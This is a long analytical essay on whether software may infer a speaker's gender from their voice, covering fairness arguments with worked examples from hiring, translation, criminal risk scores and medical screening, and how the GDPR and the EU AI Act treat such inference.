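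The call centre fails for a simpler reason. Suppose that 60% of women's calls are about bills, 60% of men's are about technical faults, and equal numbers of each call. Even a classifier that always identified gender correctly would send 40% of callers to the wrong team. With the crude pitch rule that misclassified 31% of speakers in phone interviews, the figure would be 46%, barely better than tossing a coin. Callers know why they are ringing and would say so if asked, so the centre could easily get individual evidence of what each person intends.

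The hiring tool is the hardest case for this argument. The version that learned from past hiring decisions does fail, because those decisions may reflect the prejudices of the people who made them. In that case a male-sounding voice predicts whom employers used to like and not who does the job well. But consider a tool that relies on accurate statistics and also gives full weight to everything the applicant says. Suppose that 30% of women and 20% of men leave the job within three years. Suppose also that a certain record and set of answers is four times as common among people who stay as among people who leave, for both sexes. The odds that a woman with that record will leave are

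30/70 × 1/4 = 3/28, a probability of about 10%

and the odds for a man with the same record are

20/80 × 1/4 = 1/16, a probability of about 6%.

The individual evidence has narrowed the gap but not closed it. This tool has used all the relevant information, as Lippert-Rasmussen requires, and given due weight to the applicant's choices, as Eidelson requires. Eidelson says explicitly that respect for individuals can require considering more facts, but never requires ignoring true and relevant ones. The applicant still loses to an otherwise identical man, and she would probably feel that nobody had answered her complaint.

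The argument can be strengthened in two ways to cover her. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, finds two rules in the American legal idea of individual treatment. One invalidates inferences about people from their membership of protected groups, and the other forbids treating people differently for the sake of a group's interests. Shin traces the first rule to respect for individual autonomy. Under that rule, the call centre and both versions of the hiring tool would be wrong, since they all infer something else from gender. The translation app would not be, because it infers the speaker's gender but nothing further from it. It is hard to explain, however, why the rule holds when the inference is accurate and the person's own choices have been given due weight.

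Eidelson offers a different explanation, that some acts are disrespectful only by convention. Avoiding eye contact is rude in some places because people there take it as rude. In a society where employers have long excluded women, lowering a woman's score for being a woman may be insulting even if the calculation itself is not. Eidelson applies this to racial classification and warns that such conventions can do harm when they are too broad, for example by getting in the way of policies that would repair past injustice. A convention against any use of gender would likewise count against software that infers gender from the voice in order to write *nata*.

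### Unchosen traits

The applicant may have a more direct complaint, which is that she is paying for something she never chose. In premises:

1. Nobody should bear a cost because of a trait they did not choose.
2. People do not choose their gender, or the larynx that reveals it.
3. A system that acts on gender inferred from the voice makes some people worse off because of it.
4. So the system wrongs those people.

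This argument succeeds where the previous one had trouble. The 4-point difference between the woman and an identical man disadvantages her because of her gender. This is true even though the statistics are accurate and the tool assessed her answers carefully.

But premise 1 is too broad. Societies often treat people differently by age, although nobody chooses when to be born. Fourteen-year-olds cannot vote or drive, and pensions start at a fixed age. If a voice service estimated that a caller was a child and took extra care, few people would object. Employers also reward unchosen traits, such as a singer's natural range. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that most people think it unjust to treat applicants differently by race or gender in many contexts, but not all. Many accept that the director of a film about Black life in Harlem may consider race when casting it.

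Age limits are defensible because everyone who is too young to vote now will be old enough later, so a lasting limit treats people much the same over a whole life. This defence doesn't extend to gender, because women do not generally become men later in life. The casting example suggests a more general way to repair the premise. Being Black is part of what the film role requires, not a sign of some other quality. The premise could therefore forbid disadvantaging people for an unchosen trait only when that trait merely stands in for something else. The hiring tool violates this version because it uses gender to predict future performance. So does the call centre if one of its teams has longer waits or less experienced staff. The translation app complies because the Italian word expresses the speaker's own gender.

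A second objection is that people partly choose their voices. The three voice teachers whom Netzorg and colleagues tested could get a classifier to label their voices as either gender, and speakers in different countries settle on different pitches. On this view, people who can control a trait can also avoid the disadvantages it brings.

Even if people can avoid a disadvantage by changing their voice, that doesn't mean they deserve it. People can change their religion, but hardly anyone thinks that this makes religious discrimination acceptable. A woman who learned to speak at a lower pitch to satisfy a hiring tool would have to do extra work because of her body, while a man with the same skills would not. Unlike the voice teachers, most people would also find the change difficult.

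The objection does show that whether a trait is chosen is not the only thing that matters. In the American cases that Eidelson discusses, judges complain that racial classification reduces people to an unchosen type. Eidelson instead thinks the wrong lies in ignoring what people have chosen. These two ideas lead to different conclusions about a transgender woman who has trained her voice. Her voice is partly her own work, so a translation app that uses it to write *nata* is responding to something she did. An app that ignores her voice also ignores that work, although asking her would be better than either approach.

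Premise 3 needs checking case by case, because a system can treat people differently without making them worse off. In tests by Fucci and colleagues, the translation model that used the voice most was the most accurate for both men and women. Boys and men with high voices may still be worse off because of a larynx they did not choose. But a masculine default similarly disadvantages nearly every woman, so someone who objects to unchosen disadvantages has more reason to object to the default than to the inference.

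Lippert-Rasmussen's account of discrimination supports this verdict. *Paternalistic Discrimination* quotes the view that discrimination is wrong, when it is, "because it makes people worse off". By that standard, the hiring tool is wrong and the translation app is probably not, at least when the alternative is a masculine default. Whether the call centre's routing by gender is wrong depends on the facts. It would be unobjectionable if it shortened everyone's wait.

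*Paternalistic Discrimination* considers whether policies that treat a group differently for its own good can be wrong even when they succeed. Suppose the call centre sent women to staff who explain things more slowly, and surveys showed that women were, on average, more satisfied. An engineer who rang about a fault and got the slow explanation could still object that the company had used the sound of her voice to decide what she needed, when it could have asked her. A speaker who had asked for *nato* could make the same objection if the translation app kept writing *nata*, however many other users were pleased with its guesses.

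## Is a system fairer if it cannot use gender?

An employer who worries that a hiring tool will mark women down can try to keep the tool from learning which applicants are women. Computer scientists call this policy unawareness. A developer who follows it leaves protected traits, such as gender and race, out of the data that a system uses. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of research on fairness, gives the example of résumés without gender or ethnicity. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the rule as a formula. They split what a system knows about a person, x, into protected traits x_p and everything else, x_u, and require that

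d(x) = d(x′) whenever x_u = x′_u

where d is the decision. Two people who differ only in gender must get the same result.

A rule against using gender is easy to state and check, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. It also seems to protect applicants from being judged as members of a group. That was the complaint of the woman whom an employer marked down because other women leave their jobs, and a system with no record of her gender apparently could not mark her down for that reason.

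### Why the missing trait comes back

Leaving gender out has a known flaw, because other inputs can stand in for it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this redundant encoding. In their example, deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an earlier study had predicted men's sexual orientation from the sexual preferences of their male friends. This can happen without anyone intending it or even knowing about it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a browsing history or the first name on a résumé can reveal gender.

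A voice is an unusually strong stand-in for gender. Deleting the gender column from the hiring tool's data leaves pitch and formants in the recorded answers. The tool would still satisfy the formula, because the recording is part of x_u and no two applicants submit identical recordings. Some researchers therefore want to exclude stand-ins too, which for speech software would amount to banning audio. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that nearly every useful input correlates at least slightly with a protected trait, and that some strong correlates, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

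*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) shows that a model that leaves out sex can seem fair when tested on the original data but not when the data change. The researchers compared medical risk models with and without sex as an input, and the model without it showed almost no gap between men's and women's predicted risks. They then altered two of the other inputs for every woman, so that those inputs correlated with sex. The gap grew in all the models and became largest in the one without sex.

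Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a stronger objection in *Algorithmic Fairness*, one that would apply even without stand-ins. They argue that hiding race from an algorithm can harm the people this is meant to protect, and that a preference for fairness should not change how developers build the prediction. In their view, developers should predict as accurately as possible, using race, and then decide how to use the prediction, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups. In their college admissions example, including race made the results both fairer and more efficient.

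### A translator with no cue to gender

The drawback of unawareness is clearest in translation, because the correct output depends on gender. MuST-C, the collection of TED talks from which the MuST-SHE test items were drawn, contains 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women, according to *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*. Suppose an app has to choose one gendered form for each speaker without any cue. The most accurate rule is to always use the masculine, which is right for 1,569 of 2,294 speakers (68.4%) and wrong for every woman. Choosing the masculine at random for 68.4% of speakers would match the proportions in the data but be right only 56.8% of the time.

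The always-masculine app satisfies the formula for unawareness. Demographic parity, another popular definition of fairness, requires that men and women receive each outcome at the same rate. The app satisfies this too, because both groups receive feminine forms 0% of the time.

Now let the app use some evidence v from the voice. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the speaker is a woman are

P(woman | v) / P(man | v) = [ p(v | woman) / p(v | man) ] × 725/1,569

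The app makes the fewest errors if it writes the feminine whenever these odds exceed 1, which means whenever

p(v | woman) / p(v | man) > 1,569/725 ≈ 2.16

The feminine form is more likely to be correct only if the evidence from the voice favours "woman" by more than 2.16 to 1. This threshold depends on what the developer counts. Men also contributed more sentences per talk, and the ratio is 2.49 when counting segments in the English–Italian part of the data (178,841 by men and 71,877 by women).

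The threshold puts women at a disadvantage when applied to pitch. With the Australian reading averages, a dividing line at 151 Hz misclassifies about 4% of women and 4% of men. If the TED speakers had the same spread of pitch, the most accurate line for their mix of men and women would be about 158 Hz, which would misclassify 7% of women and 2% of men. Total errors would fall slightly, but women would account for more than 60% of them despite being less than a third of the speakers.

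A weak cue may not be worth using. If a yes-or-no cue is right with probability a for men and women alike, its evidence ratio is a/(1 − a). This exceeds the required 2.16 only when a is above 68.4%. The pitch rule that misclassified 31% of speakers in phone interviews has a ratio of 69/31, or 2.23, just above that threshold. With slightly worse audio, the most accurate app would ignore the voice and write the masculine for everyone. Minimising errors on data in which men speak more can therefore be enough to produce a masculine default.

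The threshold also assumes that every error is equally bad. If the developer thinks a wrong form for a woman is k times as bad as one for a man, perhaps because women already get so many of them, the threshold becomes 2.16/k. As Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, the concern for fairness changes only how much evidence the app needs, not the evidence from the voice.

### What a good cue does to a small minority

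An example with invented figures shows how an average behaves. Suppose the voice gives the right answer for 95% of speakers in general, but one speaker in 200 has a voice that usually sounds like the other gender, and for these speakers the cue is right only 5% of the time. Overall, the cue is right about 17 times for each time it is wrong. This is far above the threshold, so the most accurate app follows the cue.

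| Speakers | Number | Right with no cue | Right with the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, typical voices | 1,561 | 1,561 | 1,483 |
| Men whose voices sound female | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Women, typical voices | 721 | 0 | 685 |
| Women whose voices sound male | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 2,294 | 1,569 (68.4%) | 2,168 (94.5%) |

Using the voice raises accuracy by 26 points, and nearly all of the benefit goes to women. The eight men whose voices sound female go from always getting the right form to nearly always getting the wrong one. Another 78 men with typical voices also get the wrong form, though each of them would probably get the right one on another recording. The four women whose voices sound male get the wrong form either way. Together, the 12 speakers with atypical voices lower average accuracy by less than half a point.

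Unawareness is better for the eight men and much worse for the 685 women. Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule that helps to explain why the translator and the hiring tool need different treatment. A system should treat similar people similarly:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here Mx is the set of probabilities with which the system gives person x each possible outcome, and D measures how far apart two of these sets are. The distance d, from 0 to 1, expresses how different two people are for the task. A man and a woman who both say "I was born in Rome" are at distance 1 for a translator into Italian, so it may translate the sentence differently for each of them. If they are equally qualified for a job, their distance for a hiring tool is 0, and it must give them the same probability of each outcome, whatever it infers from their voices.

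Under this rule, the argument becomes one about how to set d, the distance between two people. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might set them, but they admit that justifying the distances is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. This is hardest when people disagree about whether a man and a woman with the same history are similar, as they do in criminal justice.

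### Risk scores in court

Many American courts and probation services use software to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel plotted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, against scores from a version of the commercial tool COMPAS that ignores gender. Among people who scored 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5.

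The same pattern appears in a larger federal sample. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Jennifer Skeem and two colleagues, which covered 14,310 offenders and a tool that does not use gender. Among offenders the tool rated a "moderate" risk, 37% of women and 52% of men were likely to be arrested again. The tool also leaves out race, but a given score meant about the same probability of arrest for Black and White offenders. Whether leaving out a trait distorts a score should therefore be measured separately for each trait.

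A simple model from Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrates how this distortion affects decisions. Let r be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, b the benefit of preventing that crime and c the cost of detention. Detaining the defendant is worth rb − c and release is worth 0, so detention is justified when r ≥ c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detention, the threshold is 50%. Among the Broward defendants with a score of 7, the women fall below this threshold and the men above it, but a judge who knows only the score has to treat them alike. If the judge detains everyone with a score of 7 or more, some of the women in jail will be less dangerous than men with a score of 6 who go free. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), the usual correction is to add gender to the risk model, although the public may not accept such a model even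 where it is legal.

In State v. Loomis (2016), the defendant challenged Wisconsin's use of COMPAS risk scores that take gender into account. The company that makes COMPAS keeps its method secret, so the two sides could not agree on how it used gender. Loomis said that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said that it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled for the state. It reasoned that a tool that did not distinguish men from women would misclassify both, and that using gender made the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants too.

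The ruling supports using gender less strongly than this reasoning suggests. Loomis argued that using gender violated due process. He did not bring an equal protection claim, the usual constitutional objection to treating men and women differently. The court found that he had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender, and the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score. The court also barred judges from using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

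Critics of tools that use gender to predict reoffending say that they discriminate against men, because a man gets a higher score than a woman with the same record. This view treats the two as alike because they have done the same things, whereas Corbett-Davies and Goel consider them alike only if they are equally likely to reoffend. Statistics cannot settle which view is right, but part of the dispute is factual. The tools predict arrests, not crimes, so if police were quicker to arrest men for the same conduct, part of the gap between men and women would reflect policing. The federal data suggest that this is not the main explanation. At the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. The gap is wider for violent crime, even though researchers generally think that police discretion has less effect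 on those arrests.

None of these tools needs to infer gender, because courts already have it on file, so the case for including gender in a risk score does not support estimating it from a voice.

### Detecting illness from speech

Developers of medical risk models are also increasingly removing demographic traits, according to *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025). *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) compared several models that estimate cancer risk in screening patients. One examined only nodules, small growths in the lung, and performed equally well for men and women in every group of patients. PanCan2b, which includes sex as an input, systematically gave women higher risk scores. Its coefficient for sex is 0.6011, which multiplies a woman's estimated odds of cancer by e^0.6011, or about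 1.8, when all other inputs are equal. So leaving sex out can work when the remaining input shows the disease itself. But Sybil, an AI model that estimates risk from scans, made different errors for men and women. Depending on the threshold, it could miss more cancers in men or raise more false alarms for them.

Signs of disease and sex are hard to separate in speech because both change the same measurements. Suppose a hypothetical screening program gives each voice a score. Healthy men average 40 and healthy women 50, the illness adds 10 points for both, and the standard deviation is 5. A single alarm threshold of 50 misses half of the sick men and raises a false alarm for half of the healthy women. With thresholds of 45 for men and 55 for women, the program misses 16% of sick people in each group and raises false alarms for 16% of healthy people. It can make this adjustment only if it is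 given the speaker's sex or infers it from the voice.

Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026), in *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech*, trained classifiers on recordings of people holding the vowel "aah". They balanced each dataset so that half of the speakers were women and half had the disease. Models trained on one sex failed on the other. Separate thresholds for men and women would not fix this, because a model trained on one sex has learned the wrong signs of the disease for the other.

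Earlier studies disagree about which sex is easier to diagnose with Parkinson's disease from the voice. Akhaddar and colleagues cite one study with an error rate of 22% for men and 30–39% for women, and another with an accuracy of 86.9% for women and 84.3% for men. The first study attributed its result to men's voices differing less from one another, and the second to the disease changing women's voices more consistently. Akhaddar and colleagues found women easier to classify in their larger dataset. The men in their largest sample were on average seven years younger than the women (44 and 51), so age may explain part of any difference there.

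Similar differences appear in other conditions. These studies usually report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick person above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5. A depression test described in *The Human Voice as a Digital Health Solution Leveraging Artificial Intelligence* reached 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women. The most useful features for men concerned loudness and the spread of energy across frequencies, while those for women mostly concerned pitch. *HPP-Voice* (2025) found that the best type of speech model depended on both the illness and the speaker's gender. For asthma in men, models built to tell speakers apart scored 0.61 and general speech models scored 0.55, both too low for a diagnosis.

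These studies are good evidence that developers should train on both sexes and report results for each. They are weaker evidence for giving the model the patient's sex, since most did not compare the same model with and without that information. Vilenchik, Cwikel and colleagues (*Method Matters*, 2025) note that researchers disagree about whether different groups need separate models. For their study of depression, they recruited 123 women and 20 men but analysed only the women, so the accuracy figures do not show how well the method works for men.

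If a health screening program needs to know a speaker's sex or gender, it needs different information from a translation program. The right Italian ending depends on the speaker's declared gender, but the expected pitch of a healthy voice depends mostly on the larynx and on hormones. If the screening program applied women's thresholds to a transgender woman because she had stated that she is a woman, and her voice had not changed, she might get a false result. A clinic can ask patients about sex, gender and hormone treatment separately and, unlike a translation app, has a reason to do so.

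### Taking gender out of the voice

Because the audio itself reveals gender, a developer who wants a truly unaware system has to remove the trait from the model's internal states. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* mentions projection as a popular way to remove stand-ins. In its simplest form, the developer averages the states for women's recordings, μ_F, and for men's, μ_M, and takes the difference δ = μ_F − μ_M. Each state h then becomes

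h′ = h − (δᵀh / δᵀδ) δ

which deletes the part of h that lies along δ. Applied to δ itself, the formula gives zero, so afterwards the averages for women and men are identical, and a classifier that relies on a weighted sum of the inputs cannot use them to separate the groups. A more complex classifier still might. For example, women's pitch varies more than men's, and equal averages do not remove a difference in spread.

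The method deletes anything else that lies along δ, which in speech could be a lot. Formants also distinguish vowels, and pitch can mark a question or an emotion. Removing gender thoroughly would therefore probably make some words or tones harder to recognise, although how much depends on how the model stores them.

In translation, a system that cannot use the speaker's gender probably disadvantages women. Fucci and colleagues tested two newer models whose adapters accidentally erase much of the information about the speaker's gender. These models used masculine forms for women far more often than the older ones did, although other differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

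Erasing gender information makes more sense for the hiring tool, where no correct answer depends on gender. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes a less drastic approach. Before release, developers use demographic data, or estimates of it, to test whether a model's inputs act as stand-ins for demographic traits and to train a second model that adjusts those inputs. The model that makes the decisions never receives the demographic data. The experiments used synthetic data and two public datasets about income, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on recordings.

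### Finding a gap requires labels

Both projection and the adjuster need gender information to remove gender. The developer cannot calculate δ without knowing which recordings come from women. Checking whether a system treats people equally also requires gender information. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, points out that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

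Speech recognition is a good example because the program does not need to know who is speaking. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* cites a 2017 study by Rachael Tatman for the finding that recognisers trained on too few women transcribe women much less accurately. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a recogniser gets 5% of men's words wrong and 10% of women's. Tested on the mix of speakers in MuST-C, with equal numbers of words per talk, it has an average error rate of 6.6%. The average does not show that the error rate is twice as high for women, and finding this out requires knowing which recordings are women's.

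Some researchers leave out the gender label when they test a model as well as when they build it. *A Multidimensional Data-Driven Hybrid Transformer Framework for Non-invasive Continuous Blood Pressure Prediction* (2026) had a field for sex in its data but did not use it as an input or report results by sex. The paper warns against taking its overall results as evidence that the model works equally well for men and women. By contrast, *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports results for women and men separately.

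A company without gender labels might estimate gender from the recordings and use the estimates in an audit. If the two groups are the same size and the estimates are wrong at random for a share e of each, the measured gap between them is (1 − 2e) times the true gap. With a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, a true gap of 5 points would be measured as 4.5, which is close enough to reveal the problem. With the phone pitch rule, which is wrong 31% of the time, the same gap would be measured as 1.9.

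But a gender classifier's errors are rarely random. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) includes a proof that a system can be fair with respect to a guessed trait and still unfair with respect to the true one. Suppose a speech recogniser is tested on 100 men and 100 women, and ten of the women have unusually deep voices. It gets 40% of those ten women's words wrong and 5% of everyone else's, so the true error rates are 8.5% for women and 5% for men. If a gender classifier labels the ten women as men, an audit will show error rates of 5% for women and 8.2% for men. The company would conclude that its product serves men worse, and might try to fix the wrong problem.

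An audit therefore needs labels that speakers supply themselves, but only for the test recordings. A company could recruit 500 volunteers who state their gender, without collecting it from customers. A random sample of 500 American adults would include only about three transgender people, too few to measure an error rate, so the company would have to recruit transgender volunteers deliberately.

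## What does European law forbid, regulate and allow?

Three bodies of European Union law restrict what a company may do with software's estimate of a speaker's gender, though none forbids making the estimate from a voice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs information about identifiable people. The AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026, bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others according to their risk. Equality law, which is older than both, limits how far employers and businesses may treat women and men differently.

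### Two definitions of biometric data

The GDPR and the AI Act both define biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Only the GDPR also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI Act omits those words because it also aims to cover systems that use bodily data for purposes other than identification. The Commission counts the voice among behavioural characteristics, along with gait and typing rhythm.

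A voice pitch of 199 Hz, which many women share, is not biometric data under the GDPR, but it is under the AI Act if it belongs to an identifiable person, such as a caller with a known phone number. A bank's voiceprint of a customer is biometric data under both laws.

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data without an exception such as explicit consent. These categories are racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone, such as a voiceprint. The AI Act is less strict about voiceprints. The European Commission does not treat a system as high-risk if it checks the voice of a customer who is knowingly logging in, but it does if the system matches recordings against a database without the speakers'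 active involvement.

Gender is not on the GDPR's Article 9 list of specially protected data, so a gender estimate falls under the regulation's ordinary rules. A company needs one of six lawful grounds to make the estimate, such as consent, necessity for a contract, or a legitimate interest that the speaker's own interests do not outweigh. It must also tell speakers what the estimate is for and use no more data than that purpose requires.

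Article 9 could still apply for two reasons. First, a speech model's internal states hold far more than pitch and may be detailed enough to single out a speaker. They could then meet the GDPR's definition of biometric data, but Article 9 covers such data only when a company uses them to identify someone, which a translation app does not do. Second, a fact that seems harmless can reveal a sensitive one. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that the name of an official's partner was sensitive data because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. A customer record that pairs "declared gender: woman" with "voice: male" could similarly reveal that someone is transgender. Article 9 does not list gender identity, so its protection would probably depend on whether the record also revealed something about health, such as hormone treatment.

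### The ban on inferring certain traits

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act has banned biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals in order to work out their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their religion or philosophy, their politics, or whether they belong to a trade union. Software designed to detect from a caller's voice whether they are gay would be illegal whether or not it worked. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

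Gender is not on this list, although Europe's data protection authorities, in *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, and campaign groups had called for a ban on inferring it. Lawmakers do not seem to have overlooked it. Recital 16, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, names sex first among the categories into which a biometric system might sort people. Lawmakers also amended Article 5 in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, adding bans on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. The list of forbidden inferences did not change, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

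### Which categorisation counts as high-risk

Companies may sell high-risk systems if they first meet requirements that include assessing and reducing risks, examining their data for bias, keeping technical records, allowing for human oversight and reaching an appropriate level of accuracy. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, including, in point 1(b), biometric categorisation according to "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics".

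The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 limit this phrase to the traits in Article 9 of the GDPR. Since Article 5 of the AI Act already bans inferring most of those, the Commission considers ethnic origin, genetic data and health the important ones here. Its examples of high-risk systems include software that detects early signs of disease in patients' gait and airport cameras that sort passengers by ethnic origin. It excludes two gender classifiers from the category, one that estimates customers' gender from their typing to personalise advertising and one that estimates travellers' age and gender from their faces at the border. The border system could still be high-risk under a different heading if officials used its estimates to assess the risk a traveller poses.

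The European Commission gives no example of gender inferred from speech, but its reasoning also applies to the voice. By that reasoning, a program that detects Parkinson's disease from speech would be high-risk because it infers health, but one that only estimates the speaker's gender would not. Accent is harder to classify. The Commission discusses software that analyses an asylum seeker's dialect to check their country of origin. It says this is not biometric identification, but refers readers to its sections on categorisation and asylum, under which the software might still be high-risk.

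Critics object that sex is a protected characteristic in EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids sex discrimination, as do directives on employment and on goods and services. CDT Europe, the European arm of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, has called for a wider reading of the category.

The wording of the Act gives the critics a good argument. If "protected" meant only the Article 9 traits, it would be redundant in the phrase "sensitive or protected". The narrower reading comes from recital 54, which refers to sensitive traits "protected under Article 9(1)" of the GDPR, but the Court of Justice has long held that recitals are not binding and cannot override a law's operative text. The Commission's reasoning also fits gender. It justifies the high-risk label partly by the risk of discrimination, and it names gender among the likely grounds of discrimination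 when it discusses biometric identification.

The main difficulty with the wider reading is that it would cover too much else. Because the Charter also forbids discrimination based on age and language, every age check that relies on a face or voice would become high-risk, including those that keep children off gambling sites, and perhaps so would software that detects which language someone is speaking. Article 6(3) of the Act partly remedies this by letting a provider exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The provider must document its reasons and, according to the European Commission, register the system. The exemption is unavailable for profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal aspects, but the Commission accepts that merely sorting people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling. So the wider reading would burden age checks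 less than it first seems to, though their providers would still have paperwork.

The choice between the narrow and wide readings matters most to people whom gender classifiers often misclassify. Under the narrow reading, the high-risk rules do not require a call centre to find out how often its classifier gets transgender callers wrong. Under the wide reading, the provider would have to examine its data for bias and declare the system's accuracy.

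The guidelines are still a draft. The compliance firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It did not appear to have done so by early December. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow it. The critics' view may be considered again, because in November the forum that advises on the AI Act elected CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, as one of its two chairs, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

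The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026), the last rules, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, start to apply on 2 August 2028.

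### When a translator categorises people

The Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose, which must be to put people into particular groups using their biometric data. A translation model that learned to write *nata* after hearing women's voices does not have that purpose, because it produces a translation without labelling the speaker. A developer could therefore argue that the definition does not cover it.

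The argument is weaker for an app that runs a separate gender classifier and passes the result to the translator. Such an app might still rely on an exception in the same definition, for categorisation that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons". The classifier is plainly ancillary to the translation, but whether it is strictly necessary is doubtful, because the app could ask users which forms they want.

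Recital 16 suggests a more generous test, under which a feature qualifies if it cannot be used without the main service. Its example is an online shop's filter that analyses a customer's face or body to preview a product. The shop could sell the product without the filter, so if the filter qualifies, "strictly necessary" cannot mean that the service would fail without it. On that test, a gender classifier that works only inside a translator would probably qualify too. A developer could not use the exception for a general-purpose classifier disguised as such a feature, since the recital excludes features that exist to get around the Act.

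The call centre has no comparable defence. Its software exists to put callers in groups, and the centre could answer the phone without it.

### The duty to tell people

Even when categorisation is not high-risk, Article 50(3) requires anyone who uses the system professionally to inform the people exposed to it. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and is not limited to sensitive traits. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* and AKOS's *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator, both give sorting people by age as an example. A classifier that sorts callers by gender must therefore be covered too.

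People must receive the notice no later than their first exposure to the system. AKOS accepts text, icons, speech or a combination, adapted to the place and the audience. A call centre that estimates gender in the first few seconds would need to say so in a message before the caller speaks. According to AKOS, Article 50 requires the company to explain how the system operates but not why the company uses it. The GDPR does require the company to state its purpose. Stephenson Harwood puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

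A notice is weaker than consent, because Article 50 gives callers no right to have the software switched off. Giving notice also does not legitimise intrusive or discriminatory uses that other rules forbid, as the European Commission (2026) stresses in its final guidelines on Article 50.

The duty applies only to professional use, so a tourist who uses a phone to translate a stranger's speech owes the stranger no notice under the Act. The company that runs the app might owe notice if it counts as the system's user and the app categorises people.

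### Emotion in the voice

The AI Act is stricter about emotion than about gender. It bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and Annex III makes them high-risk everywhere else. The European Commission says call-centre software is high-risk if it uses customers' tone, pitch and volume to judge whether they are angry, even if it never identifies them. The ban would apply if the same software judged whether the call-centre staff were angry.

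Detecting a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless the software uses it to conclude that the speaker is angry. Physical states such as pain and tiredness are not emotions under the Act. The rules still apply if a company calls anger an "attitude".

A call centre can therefore face heavier duties for guessing that a caller is annoyed than for guessing that she is a woman. The Commission justifies the stricter rules partly on scientific grounds, because people express emotion differently across cultures and from one occasion to the next. Gender classifiers are much more reliable for most speakers, but this does not fully justify the lighter rules, because a reliable estimate of gender also makes it easier for a company to treat women worse.

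### Uses that are high-risk whatever the trait

Most of Annex III depends on what a system decides, not on which traits it uses. Tools are high-risk if they select or evaluate job applicants, assess creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or rank emergency calls. A hiring tool that scores recorded answers is high-risk even if it contains no gender classifier. A speech clock, a program that estimates age from the voice, is also high-risk if an ambulance service uses it to decide which callers need help first.

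Providers cannot avoid these rules by dividing a system into parts. Under the draft guidelines, components whose joint output shapes a decision count as one system, so a gender classifier that feeds a hiring tool is part of a high-risk system. Having a recruiter make the final choice does not remove the high-risk label, since human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems. The Article 6(3) exemption would not apply either, because it excludes profiling, which includes predicting how well an applicant will perform.

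Some organisations must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system (Article 27). This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that bought the hiring tool would have to make the assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027.

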